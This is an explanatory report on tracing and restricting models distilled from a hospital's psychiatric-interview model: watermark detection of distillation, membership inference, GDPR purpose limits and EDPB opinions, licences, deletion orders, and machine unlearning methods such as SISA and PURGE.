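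The formula assumes that each token is a separate piece of evidence. If an interview repeats "over the past two weeks" 30 times, the key favours the same tokens each time, and the tester has in effect counted one coincidence 30 times. Testers therefore count each sequence only once. Even this may not be enough, because a key may happen to favour phrases that are common in ordinary language. Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each method on unmarked text, kept the one whose p-values came closest to what chance would produce, and checked the false alarm rates of the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

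### Tracing students through the teacher's text

A watermark that favours half the vocabulary slightly distorts what the model writes. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, present a watermark from Meta that avoids this for any single token. For each candidate token *v*, the key and the preceding tokens produce a number *R*ᵥ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If the model gives the token probability *p*ᵥ, the software picks the token with the highest value of

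*R*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ)

Suppose the model is choosing between "sad", with probability 0.6, and "low", with probability 0.4. If the key gives them the numbers 0.3 and 0.8, their values are about 0.13 and 0.57, and the software picks "low". Averaged over all possible numbers, it picks "sad" exactly 60 per cent of the time. But the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, which a tester with the key can detect. If the model is almost certain of the next word, the key hardly affects the choice, so formulaic text carries a weak mark.

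With one key, the same prompt would always produce the same answer. TextSeal switches at random between two keys to restore some variety, though this slightly weakens detection.

To test whether the mark survives distillation, the researchers used a teacher model with 14 billion parameters to generate solutions to 5,000 maths problems. They discarded some, mainly because they were wrong or repetitive, and fine-tuned a student model with 3 billion parameters on the remaining 2,352. They then fed the student those same solutions and recorded the token it ranked as most likely at each position. These predictions favoured the key's tokens so consistently that the p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. Marking the text didn't make it less useful for training. The student's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 64.5 to 79.9 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent for a student trained on unmarked solutions.

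That p-value comes from a favourable set-up, in which the tester has both the training text and the student's predictions. If the firm had collected interviews through the hospital's online service, the hospital's logs would contain the text. The predictions would be harder to get, because the firm has no reason to grant access to its model unless a court or regulator orders it to.

If the hospital hands over its model's parameters, a watermark like TextSeal offers no protection, because it is in the software that picks the tokens and the firm can run the model with different software. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) put the mark in the parameters instead. They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts. They trained three secretly chosen experts to prefer tokens from a secret list. The owner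 needs only a text to test it for the mark. The owner runs the text through the marked model, finds the positions where those experts were active, and checks whether the next token is on the list more often than expected.

Across eight models, the test detected an average of 92.5 per cent of marked texts, with a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent. To study distillation, the researchers had two marked models continue 40,000 openings of web pages, then used each model's output to fine-tune a student, an ordinary model without experts. The test flagged 79.2 per cent of one student's texts and 81.1 per cent of the other's, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 per cent for students of unmarked teachers.

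These rates apply to single texts, but a tester can collect several. If each text from an unmarked model had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten texts would produce five or more false alarms about once in eight million tries. The errors may not be independent, because a secret list can happen to match a whole style of writing. When te Lintelo and colleagues had unmarked models always choose their most likely token, the false alarm rate rose as high as 5.5 per cent, so the owner would need to compare the suspect model's text with unmarked text generated in the same way.

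Further training and paraphrasing can also weaken the mark. After 1,000 more training steps on ordinary web text, the test still detected 60.4 per cent of one marked model's texts and 65.5 per cent of the other's. When another model paraphrased their texts, detection fell to 34.9 and 57.0 per cent respectively. A firm that had the hospital's interviews rewritten before using them would remove much of the evidence with little effort, even if it didn't know about the mark. Marking also has a drawback for the owner, because the marked models' text was 14 per cent worse on average by perplexity, although their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

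### Testing a model from the outside

A patient's lawyer can normally send the firm's service some inputs and read the answers, but nothing more. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a paper from October 2026, developed a test for this situation, provided the suspect model returns text. It needs a separate small model, called a probe, and works as follows:

1. The tester collects answers from the suspect model and calculates how the probe's parameters would have to change to make those answers more likely. This gives a direction in the space of possible parameters.
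2. The tester does the same for text from the teacher, marked once with the real key and then with many decoy keys that nobody ever used in the teacher's service.
3. The tester removes the directions that answers from unrelated models have in common, because these reflect the task and not the mark.
4. If the suspect's direction is closer to the real key's than to nearly all the decoys', the suspect probably learned from text marked with the real key.

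With *M* decoys, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (*M* + 1)

so a tester who wants to reach 0.001 needs at least 999 decoys. The calculation assumes nothing about how language works. If the suspect has never learned from the marked text, the real key is just another random key and has no better chance than the decoys of coming first.

Chang and colleagues tried the test on 1,200 student models distilled from one teacher model on mathematical reasoning. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it detected 79 per cent of them when the mark depended on one preceding token and 45 per cent when it depended on three. The best earlier test detected 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. The test still worked after students were compressed or given further reinforcement learning, but more training on unmarked text weakened detection. Because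 the test missed most students when the mark depended on three tokens, a negative result would not rule out distillation by the firm.

Such tests could soon apply to many models. Anthropic marks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues, and Google does the same for Gemini. These companies mainly want to catch competitors that copy their models, but a hospital that generates its interviews with its own marked model could use the same methods.

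All of these marks are in text, but the insurer's service depends on numbers, such as a 70 per cent probability of depression, and the firm may have trained its student only on those. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related case, in which the student writes every answer and the teacher only grades it. They had the teacher slightly favour certain habits, such as solving a geometry problem with coordinates instead of a classical proof. Answers that were good enough gained or lost 5 per cent of the grading range, depending on which alternative they used. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, students picked up the preferences from the grades alone.

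The test identified all 8 of the marked students and none of the 40 unmarked control models. With so few models, the results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69 per cent and a false alarm rate as high as 7 per cent. The method also suits the hospital poorly. Changing the grade of a maths answer by five points does little harm, but if the hospital shifted its estimates of depression to leave a trace, it would knowingly give clinicians wrong figures.

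Federated learning gives anyone who wants to remove marks another way to do so. In this kind of training, several institutions each train on their own data and send only the resulting parameter changes to a central server. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, found that one kind of watermark could remain detectable when only 2 of 30 participants had marked their data, but became undetectable when the server discarded unusual changes, with almost no loss in the model's quality.

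### Data that nobody marked

The hospital can watermark text that its model writes from now on. It could also have a language model rewrite existing transcripts to add a watermark. Fernandez and colleagues found that this works well for books and encyclopaedia articles, which can be worded in many ways, but poorly for computer code, where a small change can break the program. They did not test clinical interviews. Rewriting could remove the hesitations and odd phrasing that a clinical researcher wants to study, and it cannot watermark the sound of a patient's voice.

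If the data carries no mark, the main alternative is membership inference. The attacks described earlier require many comparison models, and only a large AI company can train those at the scale of a general model trained on trillions of tokens. In 2024 Duan and colleagues tested simpler attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and most did barely better than guessing. Training on a passage about once among billions changes a model very little, so the model handles that passage much like a similar one it was never trained on.

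Some studies had reported better results, but they often took the unseen texts from after the model's training data ended, so a test could succeed merely by recognising newer topics and vocabulary. The same problem would arise in court. To show that a low false alarm rate applies, the patients' lawyer would need interviews that resemble the patients' in every relevant way but were certainly not in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that without such a comparison, membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data.

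A watermark avoids the problem because the hospital picks the key at random. The unused keys provide the fair comparison, since only training on the marked text could bias a model toward the real key. Planted canaries work for the same reason if the hospital picks each one at random from a set of equally plausible sentences and keeps a list of the rest. Both methods require the hospital to act before it releases anything.

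### From the model back to a patient

A successful test shows that the firm's model learned from text marked with the hospital's key, but not how the firm got the text. The firm may have queried the hospital's service in breach of its terms, bought the interviews from someone who had removed the licence, or scraped them from a website where a third party had posted them. The hospital could narrow this down by using a different key for each customer, but testing more keys makes a chance match more likely, so the evidence for any one key has to be stronger.

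The test also doesn't identify anyone's recording. The mark comes from the software or the parameters that produced the text. If the hospital retrained its model without patient 417's recording and kept the same key, the test would detect the mark just as clearly in a student of the new model as in a student of the old one.

Giving each patient a separate key is unlikely to solve this, because one person's interviews contain few tokens, and the table above shows how quickly a weak preference disappears in a small sample. If the hospital tested keys for 1,000 patients at a threshold of 0.001, it would also expect one false match even if the firm had used none of the data. A clearer trace of one patient's key in the firm's model would mean that the patient's words had influenced the model more strongly, which differential privacy is meant to prevent. A hospital that trained with a small ε would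 therefore have made this kind of tracing impossible.

Patients therefore need the hospital's own records as well. A watermark test can link the firm's model to the hospital's, and a list of the recordings used in each training run can link the hospital's model to patient 417. Together they show that the patient's recording was among the sources of a model the insurer uses, though not how much difference it made. Both depend on the hospital, which has to keep the list, protect the key and be willing to run the test. If the hospital broke its promise by selling the model to the firm, it has little reason to do any of this.

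## Extending purpose limits from data to trained models

Even if the hospital can show where the firm's model came from, it still has to identify a rule that the firm or the insurer has broken. If the model counts as personal data, the GDPR has several such rules, including purpose limitation. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict who may use it, and any limit must come from a contract or another law.

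### When a model counts as personal data

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether models trained on personal data always count as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) and said that national authorities have to assess each model separately.

Some models contain personal data by design. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice, and a model built to answer questions about people in its training data. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Parameters can contain personal data without having a separate field for each person, because information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

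A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant probability of anyone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it, or obtaining such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to provide evidence, such as records of how it reduced identifying details before training and tests of how well the model withstands current attacks. The EDPB also mentions membership inference, which means working out whether a person's data was in the training set, so a model might fail the test even if it never reproduces training text.

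By this standard, the hospital's model and the firm's may differ in legal status. If the hospital's model can complete an identifiable patient's account of a suicide in the family, it is personal data, and giving the parameters to the firm discloses health data. The hospital would then need a legal basis, an exception under Article 9 and a purpose compatible with clinical research. The firm's student model is more likely to be anonymous, since distilled students usually reproduce much less memorized text than their teachers. If it is anonymous, the firm can sell its service to the insurer without meeting any of those conditions for the patients' data.

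The EDPB's opinion does not analyse when a new purpose for a model is compatible with the original one, even if the model is itself personal data, though it notes that Article 6(4) may be relevant when developers build or deploy models. It also leaves out the special rules on health data and on automated decisions. A dispute over the hospital's model would probably depend on all three issues.

### When the original training was unlawful

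The EDPB also considered models that developers had trained without a legal basis. This would be the case if the hospital had used patients' recordings without asking for their consent and no other legal basis applied. The consequences depend on whether the model retains personal data and on who deploys it.

If the hospital deploys the model and the model retains personal data, an order against the training can also affect the deployment, because a hospital that has to delete data cannot go on processing it inside the model. Without such an order, the authority has to decide whether training and deployment serve separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects deployment. If the hospital relies on legitimate interests to deploy the model, the unlawful training counts against it, partly because patients may not expect the later use.

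If the hospital passes such a model to the firm, the firm must be able to show that its own processing is lawful. The authority should ask whether the firm checked the source of the data and looked for a data breach or a ruling against the hospital. The EDPB expects a more thorough check where deployment creates greater risks for the people in the training data, so a firm buying a model trained on psychiatric interviews should probably do more than rely on the hospital's assurances. Article 19 may also require the hospital to tell the firm when it erases unlawfully processed data. That would fill the gap in notification described earlier, but only where the model retains personal data.

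The outcome changes if the hospital anonymises the model before anyone deploys it and someone can demonstrate the anonymity. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and the EDPB concludes that the unlawful training should not affect it. The GDPR still protects the applicant when the insurer runs their phone call through the model, but the hospital's original breach does not make the scoring unlawful.

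A developer could therefore train on data it had no right to use and produce a model that others may lawfully run. One defence of this result is that the GDPR regulates the processing of information about people, and if nobody can learn anything about a patient from the model, running it does not process that patient's information. The developer also remains answerable for the training, and an authority can fine it or order it to erase the data it processed unlawfully. Where that isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if the measure is proportionate. But the opinion describes no similar power over a firm that holds only an anonymous model.

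In the original example, the patients consented and the hospital trained its model lawfully, so a buyer of the model has even less to worry about. The hospital did break a promise about how people would use the model, but none of the EDPB's cases covers that.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

By early December 2026, the Digital Omnibus had changed the AI Act but not the GDPR. The AI Act amendments took effect in July and postponed some deadlines, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The member states' governments agreed on their position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can start only then.

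The most disputed amendment is a new Article 88bis, which would state that organisations may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, though lawyers dispute whether it covers training. The governments opposed an earlier version in April, when Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the provision returned six months later.

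Commentators disagree about how much the new article would change. The privacy campaign group noyb warns in its statement *AI* (2026) that any processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful. The governments added references to the right to object and to organisational safeguards, but noyb points out that these apply anyway. Cornelißen expects that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which requires this.

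The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, finalised in November, set out the current test. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. All three conditions would remain under Cornelißen's interpretation, which fits the reported wording better. But an explicit permission would still help companies, because they could cite it as a sign that legislators regard AI training as an ordinary use of the provision. In a survey reported by Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, 64 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed the idea, even though some of their employers might benefit.

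Two less prominent changes could matter more to the hospital's patients. The first is an exception for health and other sensitive data that ends up in training sets incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would not cover a company that deliberately collected psychiatric recordings.

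The other is a new Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. Suppose the hospital replaced names with codes and sent the interview transcripts to the firm for the firm's own purposes. The hospital would still have to justify sending them, but if the firm could not identify the patients, it might be able to train on the transcripts without the GDPR applying. The GDPR would apply again if the firm passed them to someone who could identify the patients, and it would apply throughout if the firm worked as the hospital's processor. None of these amendments would limit a finished model to a particular purpose.

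### A purpose limit for the model itself

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules to fill this gap, one for models and one for datasets:

- **Models:** nobody may train, use or transfer a model except for the purposes for which its training data was collected.
- **Datasets:** nobody may train a model on a dataset without proving the original purposes of its collection, and the training and use of the model must follow those purposes.

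Under the model rule, the firm's copy of the hospital's model would remain limited to clinical research, even if it contained no personal data. Indirect uses would also be unlawful. For example, the insurer could not lawfully build the model into a larger program that calculates premiums, even if the program used an estimate of depression internally without displaying or storing it.

The dataset rule would apply if the hospital shared anonymised recordings instead of a model. At present, a company can train on anonymous data without asking why it was collected. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require the company to trace the data to its origin, a duty they call "backward accountability". If it could not establish the original purposes, it could not train on the data.

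Neither definition mentions distillation, but the model rule seems to cover it, because a firm that queries the hospital's model to build a commercial product is using the model for something other than clinical research. The invented interviews are a harder case because the hospital generated them rather than collecting them. A company that found them online could argue that they have no original purpose of collection. To rule out that argument, the dataset rule would have to state that generated data inherits the purposes of the model that produced it.

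The ethical argument for these rules is mainly about power. Whoever holds a model that detects depression can use it on anyone whose voice they can record, including people with no connection to the hospital. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard the existence of such a model as a risk in itself, and a greater one when the public has less control over its uses. The original developer's good intentions offer little protection, because another company may buy the developer years later, or a business may commercialise a model from publicly funded research.

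Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also argue that the harm is collective. If many insurers adopt the model, people with depression may pay more whether or not their recordings helped train it. Data protection law mostly gives rights to identifiable individuals, and no single patient or applicant can prevent this harm by exercising those rights. They therefore want preventive regulation, in which a restriction is easier to justify the more seriously a model could affect people and their important legal interests. Developers would have to register any model with a potential high-risk secondary use, even if they built it for a beneficial purpose.

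However, the argument from collective harm does not fully support a purpose limit. Suppose an insurer pays volunteers to record their voices, tells them it will use the recordings to price policies, and trains a model that works as well as the hospital's. The model rule permits this, yet applicants with depression face the same higher premiums. A purpose limit would make such models harder to build, since few psychiatric patients would knowingly contribute to one. To protect applicants fully, legislators would also have to restrict the use of such models to set premiums.

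### Objections to the proposal

Many models have no single purpose. The hospital's researchers started from a general model trained partly on web pages, which people wrote for many different purposes. Under the strict merging rule, those pages would probably have no permitted purpose in common. The dataset rule, taken literally, would make such models impossible to train, because nobody could prove the purpose behind every page.

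One reply to this objection is to apply the limit only once a model has a specific purpose. The hospital fine-tuned the general model for clinical research, and that purpose could govern the fine-tuned version while the original stayed unrestricted. This concedes the objection for general models but keeps the rule for the step at which the patients' data entered the chain. It is a better reply than relying on the GDPR's existing requirement of a specified purpose for personal data, which regulators have found ways to apply to general models. The French authority, the CNIL, accepts a purpose that names the type of model and its foreseeable capabilities, but a purpose such as "a language model that can summarise, translate and answer questions" would exclude very little, and an insurer could easily stay within it.

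Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that most earlier writers considered purpose limitation incompatible with research that depends on unexpected findings. If the hospital's model turned out to detect early Parkinson's disease, a strict rule could stop neurologists from using it, though most patients would probably be glad to have it used. The rule as worded also lacks the GDPR's exceptions for compatible new purposes and further research.

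Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that limits on models help research by protecting its results from abuse. Patients might share recordings more readily if no insurer could ever benefit from them, though this prediction could be wrong. It would be simpler to add the GDPR's exceptions to the model rule. Neurologists could then use the hospital's model but the insurer still could not, so the proposal would lose little of its value.

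The cost of enforcement is the most serious difficulty. Hosting sites omitted the licence for most of the text datasets that the Data Provenance Initiative audited, and the original purpose of a dataset is probably even harder to find. A large company can hire people to trace it, while a university laboratory might have to give up on the dataset. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves complain that authorities already struggle to enforce existing data protection law against AI developers.

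An advantage of the proposal is that its dataset rule puts the burden of proof on the company. The company would have to show where its data came from, so an authority would not have to run a watermark test to prove that it had used the hospital's data. The AI Act contains a weaker version of this rule. Systems that price life and health insurance are classified as high-risk, and their providers will have to keep track of the original purpose of personal data in their training sets, though the system's purpose need not match it. Registration could also limit the cost by concentrating supervision on models with dangerous secondary uses. But a company that distils a model in secret can also invent a history for its training data, so authorities would still need technical tests for the companies most likely to lie.

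Legislators could avoid the need for tracing by banning the harmful use. In the United States, health insurers may not use genetic information to set premiums, whatever the source of that information. An authority can check compliance by examining only the insurer. However, the American ban does not cover life insurance, and legislators have to foresee each use they want to prohibit. A use ban would protect applicants better than a purpose limit, but it would not by itself ensure that the hospital keeps its promise to patients, who agreed only to clinical research.

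### Existing restrictions that follow a model

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already applies data terms to models. Researchers can get access to its large collections of human genomic data for a specific project. The project must fit the limits in the participants' consent, and the researcher's institution must sign an agreement. In a 2025 notice, the NIH extended these restrictions to generative models, which might reveal the data used to train them. Approved researchers may train a model for their project, but may not share it with outsiders or keep it after the project ends.

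The agreement binds the researchers and their institutions, and the NIH can withdraw access if they break it. It doesn't bind a company that distils the model, but the ban on sharing makes distillation much less likely. Under the same terms, the hospital could not have given its model's parameters to the firm. But the ban also prevents other scientists from examining the model or building on it, even for research that the participants would have allowed.

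Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let developers share a model while limiting how it is used. The licence released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 prohibits, among other things, fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must impose the same prohibitions on the next user. Derivatives explicitly include models distilled from the original and models trained on synthetic data it generates to perform similarly. Google's terms for its Gemma 3 models have a similar definition.

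If the hospital had used such a licence with a ban on insurance pricing added, the firm would have had to pass that ban on to the insurer. But a company that bought the invented interviews from a careless reseller might never have accepted the licence. The hospital would then need another legal claim, but it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's parameters or outputs. Developers also often drop restrictive clauses, as the audit of Hugging Face and GitHub found.

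American regulators have gone further and ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement over children's data in a weight-loss app contained a similar requirement.

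Deleting a model ends both its use and the influence of the data, and nobody has to work out which person's data affected which parameter. But the FTC acts only after a violation, and its orders bind the company concerned and those acting with it. A competitor that had already distilled Everalbum's model could have kept the resulting model. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went somewhat further, requiring the company to delete images from its face recognition system and algorithms developed with them, and to instruct third parties to do the same.

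| Measure | Whom it binds | Which models it covers | Students distilled by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH terms | Approved researchers and their institutions | Generative models trained on controlled-access genomic data | Not covered, but outsiders should never get the teacher |
| RAIL licences | Anyone who accepts the licence | The model and its derivatives | Covered if the third party accepted the licence |
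| FTC deletion orders | The company in the case | Models developed with the data in question | Usually not covered |
| Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal | Everyone subject to the law | Any model with purpose-limited training data | Apparently covered |

The main advantage of a statutory purpose limit over an agreement or a licence is that it would bind companies that never signed anything. It would still apply only within a territory, so a firm outside the EU could distil the model and sell the resulting student model to insurers there.

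### Messages from people who never agreed

An authority has far less to trace or delete if it can prevent the training. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through AI agents and similar tools, such as an agent that a user connects to an email account to draft replies. After discussions with the regulator, the companies committed not to train on private communications. The statement does not name the companies.

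The commitments matter most to people who write to the agent's user. Suppose one of the hospital's patients emails a brother about their treatment, and the brother has connected an agent to his inbox. He may have read and agreed to the company's terms, but he can't consent on the patient's behalf. The patient may not know that the agent exists, and may have no account with the company where they could change a setting. The Data Protection Commission reminds people of their right to opt out of AI training, but the patient can't use that right if they don't know about the agent.

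The company would also find it hard to rely on legitimate interests. In its opinion on models, the EDPB tells authorities to consider what people can reasonably expect, including whether their data was public and whether they have any relationship with the company. The patient wrote a private message to a relative and had no dealings with the company. The Data Protection Commission similarly concluded that training on private messages is a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR.

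Because the promise applies before training, the company can keep it by excluding the messages from its datasets, and the patient does not have to do anything. It is still only a commitment from several companies, although the regulator says it will take further action if necessary. It also covers only training, so the brother's agent can still read the email, store a summary or pass details to another service while carrying out a task. Some companies have agreed not to train on health data and other sensitive categories, but the regulator's discussions on this continue.

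Article 88bis could make the regulator's position harder to defend. Cornelißen expects that companies would still have to weigh their interests against other people's, in which case the regulator could still hold that the patient's privacy outweighs the company's wish for training data. But noyb argues that the new article would largely settle that balance in the companies' favour. If so, correspondents would have to rely on a right to object to processing they know nothing about.

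## Withdrawing consent after training and the limits of machine unlearning

If patient 417 withdraws consent after the hospital has trained its model, the hospital can delete the recording within minutes, but the recording's influence stays in the model's parameters. It is unclear whether the law requires the hospital to do anything about that. Machine learning researchers often assume that the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR covers trained models as well as records. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that this is still debated, and that it would probably be an extreme reading of the article to require erasing a model trained on thousands of people's data at one person's request. Regulators have ordered companies to delete whole models, but only after alleged violations. Machine unlearning aims to remove one person's influence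 from a model without deleting the model.

### Matching a model that never had the data

As before, *A* is the training procedure and *D* the hospital's set of recordings. The forget set, *F*, contains the recordings whose influence the hospital has to remove. The current model is *A*(*D*). The target is *A*(*D* without *F*), the model the hospital would get by training again from the start without those recordings. An unlearning procedure *U* turns the first into something like the second. It is exact if

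*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) has the same probability distribution as *A*(*D* without *F*)

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. Developers can rarely achieve exact unlearning for large models, and most research aims for approximate unlearning, where the two distributions only have to be close. One common version borrows its inequality from differential privacy. For every set *S* of possible models,

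Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no test of the model can give a particular result more than about 1.1 times as often after unlearning as after retraining. A hospital that trained with differential privacy at ε = 0.1 per patient already meets this standard for a single withdrawal without doing anything, but after 50 withdrawals its guarantee is only ε = 5.

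In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers should reserve the term for methods that aim to match a retrained model. Many papers apply it to other methods. Some of these train a model to refuse certain questions or to give certain answers a lower probability. Others overwrite one fact with another, scramble the model's internal signals on a topic, or filter its outputs without changing the parameters. If the hospital adds a filter that blocks any answer about patient 417, the recording still influences the parameters as much as before.

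Common tests count a failure to answer as success, which hides the difference between an unlearned model and one retrained without the person's data. A model that refuses every question about patient 417 gets a perfect score, but a retrained model might not. If the patient's brother also took part in the study and described the same family illness, the retrained model could still describe it. A perfect score can therefore be a sign that the model does not match the retrained one. Yoon and colleagues note that TOFU, a test built on fictitious authors, includes a retrained model for comparison, but that several later studies used TOFU without that model.

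A filter on a model's outputs can help prevent disclosure, but it cannot fulfil the hospital's promise that no model in use would reflect the data of a patient who had withdrawn. People may mostly fear disclosure, and Yoon and colleagues accept that reliably withholding the data is enough where that is the only concern. Bogen and colleagues add that removing data from training does not guarantee anything about outputs, since a generative model can produce text resembling examples that were not in its training data. A patient who fears that the model will repeat an account of a suicide in the family may therefore need a filter even after perfect unlearning.

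### Abilities that the deleted data produced

Training data can give a model a new ability, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability. In their example, a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, without that company's permission, and the training improves the developer's model at mathematics. The developer later has to make the model unlearn the data. If it trains the model to fail on the problems in that dataset, the model passes the usual tests but still solves other hard problems better than it would have without the data. To detect the remaining ability, an evaluator has to test the model on new problems and compare the results with those of a model that was never trained on the reasoning text. The developer's model should do no better than that comparison model.

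The same standard gives different results for a patient and for the hospital. If one patient in a thousand withdraws, even perfect unlearning leaves the insurer's product almost unchanged. But if the firm distilled the hospital's model without permission and has to unlearn everything it obtained that way, the forget set is the whole source of the ability. Proper unlearning would then remove most of what the firm sells, unless it could have learned the same from its other data.

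Existing unlearning methods do badly when researchers can check for a specific effect. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted harmful examples in the training data to cause a known fault, then tried to unlearn exactly those examples. The methods often failed to remove the fault.

### Suppressed content can return

According to studies that Yoon and colleagues cite, content that a model seemed to have forgotten can come back after a small amount of further training. It can also return after quantisation, in which developers store each parameter with less precision to save memory. Both steps are routine, so a firm that received the hospital's "unlearned" model could unintentionally restore a patient's words by adapting the model to its own data or to cheaper hardware.

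Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can produce almost the same outputs as one that never learned a skill, yet still relearn that skill quickly. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster. A model that started from random parameters and was trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They saw the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction.

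This suggests suppressing the unwanted content first and then distilling the suppressed model (the teacher) into a fresh one (the student). The student learns the behaviour the teacher still shows, but doesn't inherit the parameters in which the suppressed content is hidden. With each of three suppression methods, the students resisted relearning better than the suppressed models, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained only on filtered data. How much distillation helps depends on the teacher. On arithmetic, one method left the teacher with 80 per cent accuracy on the tasks to keep and 1.3 per cent on those to remove. Another left it with 62 and 6.8 per cent, and distillation helped less with this weaker teacher.

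Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_start = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × noise

The student starts as the suppressed model at α = 0 and retains nothing of it at α = 1. Higher values increase resistance but require more computing power. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power.

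That is a poor trade-off for patient 417, because the hospital knows exactly which recording to remove and could retrain without it using somewhat more compute. The method is more useful when nobody can list all the examples behind an ability, since it needed labels on only 0.01 per cent of the training data. The evidence also concerns broad abilities, such as using a language, and slow relearning does not prove that one person's influence has gone. In the earlier experiments with photographs, membership inference could detect a teacher's training records through a student that had never seen them.

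### Retraining only part of a model

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a method from 2021, reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning by limiting how far each record's influence spreads. Developers split the training data into shards, train a separate sub-model on each, and combine the sub-models' predictions, for example by averaging them. Within each shard, they add the data in slices and save a copy of the sub-model, called a checkpoint, after each one.

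Suppose the hospital splits 1,000 patients into ten shards of 100, and each shard into five slices of 20. It trains each sub-model on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on up to all five. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, the work for one shard is proportional to 20 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 100 = 300. Patient 417 is in the fourth slice of one shard, so the hospital restores the checkpoint from before that slice and repeats the last two stages without the patient's recording. This takes about 180 of the 300 units, or 60 per cent of the work for one shard and 6 per cent of the work for the whole model. The hospital also has to delete the old checkpoints from the fourth and fifth stages, because the recording influenced them too.

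The hospital should keep all of a patient's recordings in the same slice, because otherwise one withdrawal could affect many shards. The main drawback is that each sub-model learns from far fewer patients than a single model would, which usually makes its predictions worse.

### When the affected model has already taught another

Distillation undoes the advantage of SISA. Suppose the firm's student also consists of sub-models, and the firm trains each of them on the averaged predictions of all the hospital's sub-models. Patient 417's recording influenced one hospital sub-model and, through the average, every sub-model at the firm. To remove that influence, the hospital can retrain a small part of its model, but the firm has to retrain its entire student.

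Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, propose a method called PURGE that keeps the influences apart:

1. The firm divides its own training data among its sub-models.
2. Each of the firm's sub-models gets its own group of hospital sub-models as teachers, and no teacher belongs to more than one group.
3. The firm feeds in each sub-model's data in chunks. The first teacher labels the first chunk, the first two teachers together label the second, and so on. The firm saves checkpoints along the way.
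4. When the hospital retrains one of its sub-models, the firm finds the one student sub-model that learned from it and restores the checkpoint from before that teacher joined. The firm then gets new labels and repeats the training from there.

If ten student sub-models have two teachers each, the hospital has 20 shards. Each student trains first on one chunk and then on both, which takes three units of work per student and 30 in total. A withdrawal that affects a first teacher means redoing three units, and one that affects a second teacher means redoing two. The average is 2.5 units, a twelfth of the work of retraining all ten students.

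The saving shrinks when many people withdraw. A random withdrawal has a 90% chance of leaving any given student unaffected, so ten withdrawals affect 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5 students on average. The table is for a firm that handles the ten withdrawals together.

| | Ordinary distillation | PURGE |
|---|---|---|
| Students affected by one withdrawal | 10 | 1 |
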